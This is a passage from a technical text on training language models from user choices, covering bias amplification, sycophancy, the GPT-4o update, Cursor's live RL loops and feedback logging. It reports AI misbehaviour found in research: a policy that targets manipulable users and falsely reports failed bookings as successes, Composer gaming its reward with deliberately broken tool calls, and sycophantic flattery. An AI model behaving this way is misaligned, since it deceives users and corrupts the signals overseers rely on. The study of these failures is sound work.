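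Position bias is harder to correct in search engines because shuffling results pushes good ones down the page. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) proposed weighting clicks instead. If users look at the fourth result only a quarter of the time, each click on it counts four times. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) learned the weights from ordinary clicks, without a separate shuffling experiment. A chat system that shows two responses side by side can randomise their order, since users can see both.

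### Why choices can't separate content effects from quality

Random ordering works against position bias because the same response can appear in either position. A response's length doesn't change with its position, so its quality q and length effect c always enter the formula together, as q + c.

Suppose users pick answers with a table over answers without one 55% of the time. If tables help them find information, q is 0.2 and c is 0. If tables only make an answer look thorough, q is 0 and c is 0.2. Both explanations predict the same choices. As Pukdee and colleagues showed, Bradley-Terry training only fits the choice probabilities, whatever process produced them, so it learns q + c but cannot separate the two. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that, for reward models, a feature that only accompanies quality can be indistinguishable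 from one that contributes to it.

Better exploration doesn't solve this. Once users have compared many answers with and without tables, every member of an ensemble estimates the same 0.2-point lead. No epistemic uncertainty about it remains, so a selection rule such as infomax stops selecting comparisons to measure it. Exploration can even make the bias more harmful, because a learner that searches widely for high-scoring responses will also find those that benefit most from the bias.

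To tell how much of users' preference for an answer comes from bias and how much from its usefulness, a developer needs information from outside their choices. For example, the developer can pad an answer with sentences that add nothing. If people prefer the padded version, the preference is bias. On maths problems, a program can check which answer is right. For advice, the developer could ask users a month later whether it worked. Each method covers only some prompts, and none shows how much of an ordinary long answer's appeal comes from useful detail.

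### How training amplifies a small bias

In the formula for the best policy, a response's score enters through the factor exp(r/β). If two styles are equally good but bias adds 0.2 points to one of them, training multiplies the odds of that style by

exp(0.2/β)

At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the policy uses the favoured style by exp(2), or about 7.4. Although people pick that style only 55% of the time, a policy that used it in 10% of its responses before training uses it in 45% after training.

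If the trained policy becomes the reference policy for the next round, the next update multiplies the new odds by 7.4 again. After k rounds, the factor is exp(0.2k/β), the same as for a single round with β divided by k:

| Training | Odds multiplied by | Share of the favoured style |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10% |
| One round | 7.4 | 45% |
| Two rounds, new reference each time | 55 | 86% |
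| Three rounds, new reference each time | 403 | 98% |
| Any number of rounds, fixed reference | 7.4 | 45% |

The table is calculated on the assumption that each round reaches the best policy for its scores. New choices don't correct the drift, because users express the same bias when they compare the new responses. The drift slows only if users' tastes change as the style becomes more extreme, for example when answers become too long for users to want to read. If tastes change late in training, training may adjust slowly, because when one style makes up 98% of responses, only about 4% of sampled pairs contain both styles.

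A fixed reference policy limits how far biases in users' choices can shift the trained policy. The DeepMind learner's moving anchor doesn't set such a limit, so a persistent bias could keep pushing its policy in the same direction.

Training can amplify the favoured style even when it is worse than the alternative. If it is 0.1 points worse and the bias towards it is 0.2 points, the reward model still scores it 0.1 points higher. Its odds then grow 2.7-fold per round and 20-fold over three rounds, so the average reward rises while the average quality falls.

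Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version for any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't show. If p is the behaviour's share under the reference policy, one round of training changes it by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all of them. In the example, m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.64, so the share rises by 35 percentage points. If the reference policy almost never or almost always shows the behaviour, p(1 − p) is close to zero and one round changes the share little.

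The exponential gives a few very high scores a lot of influence. Suppose responses that correct a user's mistake all score 0. Of the responses that agree with the mistake, 95% score −0.2 and 5% score 0.5, for an average of −0.165. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁, which is 0.86 at β = 1 and 7.5 at β = 0.1. A trial run with a large β could therefore show agreement becoming slightly less common, even though a small β would make it much more common.

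### Length and style

In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. AI judges chose it in 64.9%, and ten of the twelve chose it more often than the annotators did. The annotators' rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points for the longer response. Some of that lead is surely justified, because longer responses often contain more information. But if only half of it were bias, that bias would be as large as the one in the example above.

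Reward models don't always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school maths problems in which either the correct solution or the incorrect one was the wordier. The last two columns show accuracy after a correction that removes the influence of length:

| Reward model | Correct one concise | Correct one wordy | Concise, corrected | Wordy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
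| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa, the weakest of the three reward models, gave higher scores to wordy solutions, while the stronger models gave higher scores to concise ones. A standard length penalty would have made the stronger models' bias worse. The correction reduced their bias with almost no loss of accuracy. After the correction, however, DeBERTa did no better than guessing, so its earlier accuracy had come mostly from length.

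Other features of style cause similar problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, in the training data of widely used reward models, some of these features appear at different rates in the responses people chose and those they rejected. Training on extra pairs designed to remove the correlation between feature and choice reduced the average gap between the reward models and human preferences by only 6.9%.

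A *style control* adds the difference in length as a separate term when fitting the choices, then drops that term when scoring responses. This assumes that people's preference for longer responses is entirely bias. If useful detail accounts for half of the 0.41-point lead, the control removes that half too, and the policy learns to leave out detail that users need.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with three strengths of length penalty, including zero, and four random seeds for each. Under the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so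 the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that caveats take up words, and a reward model tends to rate an answer without them as confident.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can show that a correction worked. Even if the test includes the true quality of every response, it can give identical results for a correction that succeeds, one that moves the bias to another feature and one that overshoots. The outcome also depends on the reference policy, which determines what the trained policy produces. Developers therefore have to train a policy, or at least pick the best of many samples, and then measure several features of the result. None of the 30 published remedies the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

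One of those remedies shows that a fixed test can mislead. On AlpacaEval, the remedy cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But within individual prompts, where the policy chooses among responses, four of the five reward models now favoured short responses, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than the original one.

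### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy or good judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people either read about an interpersonal conflict or discussed one of their own with an AI. Participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't simply take the user's side. The sycophantic replies also left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

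People also favor sycophancy when they choose between AIs rather than rate them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then selected the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than the rest to feel that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. If the other two AIs had split the remaining choices evenly, the sycophantic AI's lead over each would be 0.88 points, more than four times the bias in the example. However, the researchers built that AI to be sycophantic, and ordinary candidates from one policy differ much less.

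Data sets of ordinary choices show a weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. However, many pairs showed no difference, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This suggests that users reward agreement in particular situations rather than flattery in general.

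Training can amplify a bias that appears on only some prompts. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and used public reward models to score 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring of N ordinary samples, increasing N increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

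A few corrections that people find very convincing can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement, because the average score depends on how strongly people prefer a response as well as how often. Suppose users choose agreement 55% of the time over nine in ten corrections, but only 5% of the time over the rest. The average log-odds for agreement are then −0.11, so a well-fitted reward model scores corrections higher on average.

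Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they are more likely than an independent rater to share the mistake in the prompt. No experiment has compared the two groups directly, but the conjecture matters for any system that learns from its users, since users nearly always judge answers to prompts they wrote. Researchers could test it inexpensively by giving a sample of users' conversations to independent raters and comparing their picks with the users'.

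Sycophancy that appears after training can have sources other than users' choices. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces some sycophancy to the model that generated the training pairs, even when the pairs had nothing to do with agreement. A developer who saw only the trained policy might wrongly attribute its sycophancy to users' choices.

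The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

If agreement gains 0.2 points from bias and nothing else differs, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.2/β) and the penalty is exactly 0.2. Training with this penalty gives the policy closest to the one training would otherwise have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy. It can't make the policy less sycophantic than it was at the start. It also needs a detector that can identify both agreement and when the user is wrong. If the detector identified only agreement, the policy would be penalised for agreeing with users who are right. The researchers haven't trained a policy with this penalty.

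### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, not on choices between responses. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had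 focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

The case is good evidence that users can approve of a model that has a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published results with only that signal removed. It is also unclear whether using choices would have prevented the problem, since OpenAI's A/B tests generally track preferences in side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs ratings and usage.

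OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The tests address the fault most directly because they don't depend on users noticing it. Long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy, because a person who stays convinced that they were right in a quarrel may remain satisfied for months.

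### When users' standards change

Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that people's idea of an acceptable answer changes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models that hadn't changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say both answers were bad.

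For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and averaged 17% over the whole period. It also rose among returning voters, so newcomers can't fully explain the increase. In 2024, the period with the most data, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner didn't change, so choices between two responses stayed comparable over time even as absolute verdicts became harsher. If a learner mixes thumbs ratings from different months, this could look like a decline in its policy. The researchers removed most of the trend by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had shifted in the same month.

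Choices can vary with the rater's state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in raters' state as a separate source of bias that a reward model can absorb, and proposes an audit to detect it. These changes act as noise if they are unrelated to the responses, but become bias if, for example, raters see the longest responses at the end of a work shift.

### Users whom the policy can manipulate

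The formula for the best policy applies separately to each prompt, so the policy can learn to behave differently with different users. Suppose 2% of users favour a harmful response by 3 points and everyone else favours the safe one by 3 points. If the prompt doesn't reveal which group a user belongs to, the harmful response is picked less than 7% of the time overall, and training suppresses it. If the prompt does reveal the group, the reward model can learn that users in the 2% pick the harmful response 95% of the time, and the other users' choices no longer stop the policy from learning to give it to them.

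Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce such a strategy. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave good ratings to replies that supported harmful wishes, such as using drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the policy learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

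The policy also learned to deceive users by claiming that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error. It found these strategies only through its own random sampling, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Small changes in tone probably earned slightly better ratings at first and made more extreme replies easier to reach. The same gradual process can help passive exploration find good responses.

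Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved scores on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to see. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began trying to dissuade users from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change even in the most harmful policies, because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

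These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harm. The results show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common such users are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, but finds limited evidence on how much more manipulative AI systems will become.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a later study of training on a mixed group of users, attributes the targeting to the policy's access to users' traits. It distinguishes a policy that singles out certain users from one that becomes more likely to endorse everyone, including people who are at fault. Withholding users' profiles and stored memories during training should make targeting harder, although users often reveal the same information in conversation, but it wouldn't stop the policy from endorsing everyone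 more readily. Paid raters are less exposed to targeting because the policy usually has no information about them.

Some users may also manipulate the policy. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary accounts was enough to spread false information to other users. Limiting how much any one account can contribute would make such an attack harder, but someone with many accounts could get around the limit.

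### Who answers and who leaves

Even if every choice is sincere, the people who make them may not represent all users. Suppose that of 10,000 users, 7,000 prefer concise answers and 3,000 prefer detailed ones. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second respond when asked to choose, the system collects 350 choices for concise answers and 600 for detailed ones. The minority's preference then accounts for 63% of the choices.

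Weighting each choice by one over its group's response rate restores the balance. The 350 choices count 20 times each and the 600 count five times each, for totals of 7,000 and 3,000. The weighting adds noise, so these 950 choices are only about as precise as 645 unweighted ones. A developer can calculate response rates by language or by how often people use the system, but not by a taste it hasn't measured. If willingness to answer depends on that taste even within each group, the weights won't fix the problem. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach based on sortition, which means choosing a representative panel by lot.

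Reweighting cannot recover the choices of people who have left. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed sycophancy and stopped conversing with the AI, using it only for practical tasks. Their objections are then missing from the conversations where they matter most. Meanwhile, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received sycophantic replies were more willing to use the AI again.

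Users leaving can create a bias where none existed. Suppose half of users pick the flattering response 70% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. If a fifth of the second group's remaining users leave each round, the group makes up only 34% of users after three rounds. Flattery then wins 56% of comparisons, a lead of 0.26 points in log-odds, although nobody's taste has changed. Each update can make more of the second group leave, which increases the lead further.

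Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, analysed this feedback loop for several competing platforms. Each user follows habit with probability τ and otherwise goes to the platform whose model serves them best. Only the chosen platform learns from the visit. They proved that when τ is at least one half, a platform in some markets ends up with a model that performs arbitrarily badly across the whole population, even though a model that serves everyone well exists. The platform fits its loyal users perfectly but gets no data showing that it serves the others badly. In experiments on film ratings, census records and product reviews, similar failures also appeared when users followed habit less often.

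They propose that a platform query its competitors' models about the kinds of users it doesn't see, and train partly on the answers. They proved that this bounds the platform's error across the whole population if it can query either a market leader that serves everyone well or enough competitors, most of which do. The platforms in this analysis predict known quantities with simple models, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly to language models trained on choices. A competitor's chat model may also have learned from users with the same preference for agreement, and training on its answers would then copy that bias. Asking a random sample of former users to compare a few responses would address the missing data more directly, if enough of them reply.

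## Collecting choices from raters and users

Developers can collect choices from hired raters, a product's users, or a model. The model can be an *AI judge*, which judges which response is better, or a *simulator* like the one in the DeepMind experiment, which predicts which response people would pick.

| Source | Cost and speed | Whom the choices represent | What the source can check |
|---|---|---|---|
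| Hired raters | Expensive, slow to arrange | A small workforce, expert if the developer pays for experts | Facts and code, given enough paid time |
| Product users | No fee, continuous | The users who answer | Whether the response did what they needed |
| AI judges | Cheap, takes seconds | Nobody directly | Whatever the model knows or can test |
| Simulators | Cheapest, almost instant | The people in the old data | Nothing beyond patterns in that data |

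In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a small contract for hired raters costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers have to book maths or coding raters weeks ahead, and they can expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. Paid raters don't always check facts. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

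Users know what they were trying to do, and they sometimes find out whether a response worked, for example by running the code. But few can check a claim about law or medicine.

AI judges are more consistent than people. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on almost 80% of 300 samples, while AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%. But AI judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The judges in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) worked from nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators. Better guidelines help, but they can't specify what a particular user had in mind.

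Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from real conversations and had a model revise each response twice, once with the complaint and once without it. They then selected the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem. In those cases, a strong AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when a large model had written both revisions, and 54% of the time when a small model had.

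These two figures are rough, because an AI model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. The check was much more reliable for errors that the researchers had planted, where the judge was right 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. Judges therefore seem weakest on the faults that a capable model can't find without being told, which are also the faults where users' choices would add most.

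### Weekly batches from hired raters

The best-documented collection cycles use hired raters. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the policy, pick one of two responses at each turn and continue from it, which gave about four choices per conversation. They collected 22,000 choices about helpfulness, or about 630 a day, during about five weeks of the weekly retraining described earlier. Running several versions at once also let them see which one the workers preferred.

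Meta collected more than a million choices for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, 14 of them by Lambert's count. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model and said how strongly they preferred their choice. The helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices that raters called significantly better, but only 55% of those they called negligibly better or were unsure about. Meta trained the reward model to put a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was clear.

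Meta's next generation, Llama 3, went through six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained each reward model on all the choices collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This fits the earlier point that old choices stay useful for longer to the reward model than to the policy.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent cycle, for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It ran through 15 versions of the policy, eight of them after the public launch. The results show how quickly a reward model can become less accurate on new choices. One trained on annotators' choices up to 23 September 2024 predicted 73% of the choices in that month's batch but only 57% in October's. A reward model that also learned from the October batch reached 72% on it. When annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy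 on the next batch was 50%, no better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from changes in what users talk about rather than changes in the policy.

One version also changed too much in a single step. The reward model scored that version's responses higher than the previous version's on 71% of prompts from users, but a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

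### What product signals record

Products produce many kinds of feedback, and most of it doesn't consist of choices.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of the responses shown a user preferred | Whether any of them was good |
| Thumbs or emoji rating | A reaction to one response | Whether another response would have done better |
| Edit | The user's corrected version | Whether the user read the parts left unchanged |
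| Acceptance | That the user inserted a suggestion | Whether it proved correct later |
| Regeneration | That the user asked for another response | Why, and which response they preferred |
| Continued conversation | That the user wrote again | Whether they were pleased or still stuck |

Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, occasionally shows two responses to a prompt and asks which one the user prefers. According to Google's *Feedback*, these votes help the company understand which outputs users find most helpful, and the company uses feedback in general to improve its products and machine learning. OpenAI, as noted earlier, uses such comparisons in its tests before a launch. Lambert notes that some applications use such choices to train future models, while others use them only to compare models. His example of training is image generators such as Midjourney, where users select one of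 several images. A chat user who sees two responses can't tell whether their choice will be used for training or only for comparison.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* treats a user's edit as a preference for the edited version over the original, as an example to imitate, or as a cost that grows with the amount of editing. Treating the edit as a preference produces a pair that resembles a choice between two responses, but the user wrote the preferred one, so the policy may almost never sample it.

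Ratings are sparse as well as ambiguous. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's responses would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. In a live test, adding this model to Meta's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety raised hearts by 9.7% at a low weight and by 28% at a higher one. The higher weight also reduced helpfulness more, as measured by the helpfulness reward model. When optimised too strongly for hearts, the policy added endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely send hearts to refusals.

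Nie and colleagues tried five user signals and found most too noisy. They kept two, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, and used them only to select training examples. The main reward came from annotators' choices.

### Training on live signals at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor, has published the clearest accounts of a fast loop on real users, though it learns from acceptances and other behaviour rather than from choices. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the user presses the Tab key to accept. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

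0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and deploying a new version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

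A rejection is harder to define than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, or if the user edits something else. A programmer who stops to read a suggestion carefully can therefore count as rejecting it.

In March 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. They collect users' reactions, turn them into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and deploy it. They prefer real users to simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than the computers they use. In a live comparison, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up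 messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the records. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Later it asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems, the second after noticing that the model was editing less. Any rule for dropping records needs scrutiny, because a model's behaviour can affect which records are dropped.

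### A budget for users' choices

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a chat product could collect. Suppose it has a million conversations a day and shows two responses in 1% of them. If users answer 20% of these comparisons, the developer gets

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 2,000 choices a day

Collecting 20,000 choices, about as many as the DeepMind learner needed for its tenfold saving, would take ten days. Collecting 200,000 would take 100 days. The developer then has to decide how often to update the policy that users see:

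| New policy | Choices per update | Complete updates in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| After every 64 choices | 64 | 312 |
| Every five hours | 417 | 48 |
| Every day | 2,000 | 10 |
| Every week | 14,000 | 1 |

The first schedule produces a new policy every 46 minutes, which leaves little time for safety tests. A batch that small also comes mostly from countries where people are awake, so the policy could drift towards European tastes in the morning and American ones in the evening. Daily batches even this out. A developer can still train on batches of 64 but deploy the result every five hours, so that six or seven consecutive batches contain responses from the same policy. The experiments on data age described earlier suggest that a lag this short does little harm. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that refreshing the reward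 model at fixed intervals worked over a reasonable range of intervals, although its feedback came from an AI model.

Noise is a reason to use larger batches. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found that they needed large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Having people choose between two responses to the same prompt removes some of that noise, because a hard prompt makes both responses harder to get right. But nobody has published a test with real users in which each update uses 64 choices.

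Feedback can also arrive late. If a user runs the suggested code and answers two days later, a policy on the fastest schedule will have changed 62 times. The reward model can still use the choice if the system stored both responses. Closing each batch after an hour and dropping later answers is a greater risk, because it would keep first impressions and lose the answers of people who tested the code. Late answers should enter a later batch. Cursor expects this problem to grow as its models take on longer tasks. It expects feedback on those tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

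Showing comparisons in 5% of conversations would cut the ten days to two if users kept answering at the same rate. It would also interrupt five times as many conversations a day, and users may stop answering if they are asked often.

### The cost of exploring on users

The developer doesn't pay users for their choices, but collecting them takes users' time. In the example, the developer shows users a second response 100,000 times over ten days. If each takes 30 seconds to read, users spend up to 833 hours reading them, or two and a half minutes for every choice the developer receives.

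Active exploration adds risk because it deliberately shows responses that may be worse. Suppose half the comparisons include an exploratory response, and one in a thousand of those contains a serious error that an ordinary response would have avoided. Users would see five such errors a day, or 50 over the ten days. Seeing both responses protects users who can tell which one is wrong. Others may act on the error, and their choice may also train the reward model to score such errors higher.

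One argument for exploring with real users is that a policy that never tries anything new can keep giving everyone a mediocre response. On a service with a million conversations a day, if ten days of exploration made one more conversation in a thousand succeed, 1,000 more would succeed every day from then on. Real users also bring tasks that no rater would think to invent. But the users who read the bad responses may not be the ones who benefit, and many won't know that they are taking part, whereas hired raters know and are paid.

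The case for exploring is strong when users can easily spot and undo a mistake, as with the format of a summary or code they will test anyway. It is weak for questions about drug doses or from people in crisis, because an error can do lasting harm and users can't judge the answers, which makes their choices poor evidence. Developers can send such prompts to paid experts instead.

Several safeguards reduce the risk without ending exploration. Meta gives users only models that have passed automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Classifiers then block unsafe prompts and responses during conversations. Developers also limit how many people see a new model. Nie and colleagues typically gave each test version 10% of traffic. In the invented product, that would be 100,000 conversations a day, ten times as many as the comparisons use. After the GPT-4o update,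 OpenAI planned to have volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers have clearly consented, but they are probably keener on new features than most users.

Every filter also limits what the learner can find out. If a filter blocks all responses that name a drug dose, users never compare them, so their choices can't show whether the filter is blocking correct and useful answers. Unless the developer also applies the filter during policy training, the reward model will score such responses there with no evidence about them. Training can also change the policy's answers to classes of prompts that were excluded from collection. A policy that picks up a breezy tone from casual chats may use it with someone in crisis, and no choices from such conversations would correct it. Having experts judge a sample of the blocked responses and the policy's answers to excluded prompts would provide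 evidence that users' choices can't.

### Consent and privacy

Choosing a preferred response can make more text available for training than the user expects. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they give feedback, the entire conversation may still be used, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI gives the example of a thumbs rating and doesn't mention side-by-side choices.

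Anthropic has a similar exception. It may use content that users submit as feedback even if they have opted out of training on their chats. It keeps feedback for up to five years, compared with 30 days for the chats of people who opt out (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans in August 2025 whether it could train on their chats. Users previously had to switch this on, and now they have to switch it off (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025).

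Both companies exclude business customers by default, so choices from consumer products may be poor evidence of how people use the models at work. Google warns users not to give feedback on conversations that contain sensitive or personal information, which removes another large group of prompts. These limits are worth accepting, but developers can't treat the remaining choices as a sample of everything people ask.

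### What to log with each choice

A record that holds only the prompt and the winning response is nearly useless, because training also requires the losing response. Other details become useful only when someone tries to correct a bias or explain a failure, and by then the developer often can't reconstruct them.

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Every response shown, in order | To fit the reward model and estimate the effect of position |
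| The candidates not shown | To test other selection rules and see what the filters removed |
| The probability of showing this comparison | To recover averages for all conversations |
| The policy's probability for each response | To correct for changes in the policy since sampling |
| Versions of the policy, reward model and filters, with sampling settings | To trace a fault to the update that caused it |
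| Times of display and answer, including missing answers | To measure delays and response rates |

The probability of showing a comparison matters most when a system chooses which comparisons to show. Suppose a new policy competes against the old one, and the ensemble disagrees on the prompts in 10% of a million conversations. The system shows comparisons in 10% of these disputed conversations and 1% of the others, and users answer both kinds equally often. The new policy wins 45% of the disputed comparisons and 55% of the rest. Since the system has shown 10,000 disputed comparisons and 9,000 others, the raw win rate is 49.7%, which makes the new policy look slightly worse than the old one. Weighting each comparison by one over its probability of being shown gives the correct win rate across all conversations, 54%.

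Google says the data it records include the response options, the vote, the model, its parameters and system metadata. It doesn't mention display order or selection probabilities, though the metadata could include them. Developers also need to link each logged choice to its conversation so that they can remove the choice if the user deletes the chat.

### Designing the question

The wording and placement of a feedback request affect who answers and what they think they are judging. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this with the online marketplace eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback on those features. They then had 24 eBay staff rate the feedback tools of 12 products, and watched 13 eBay users report imagined problems through a prototype.

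Users recognised thumbs icons easily and mostly preferred them to the alternatives, including a five-star scale. But some looked for another way to report serious problems, because they took the thumbs for a simple vote. Even when the screen showed only one generated item, users disagreed about whether the thumbs rated that item or the whole feature. Most liked a short list of preset reasons, although many didn't realise they could select several.

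Most of the products didn't explain what would happen to the feedback. Privacy notices, where they existed, usually appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote. Only two of the 13 users expected that the product might send information they hadn't typed in, such as their location or purchase history, with their feedback.

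Frik and colleagues recommend a visible label that invites feedback, six to eight preset reasons plus an optional comment box, a separate route for serious problems, a privacy notice beside the send button, and a few seconds to retract the feedback. The evidence for these details is thin. The study had few testers, all aged 36 to 70, and didn't measure whether the new design brought in more feedback or improved a model. eBay funded the work and employs two of the researchers, though the other two ran the user tests.

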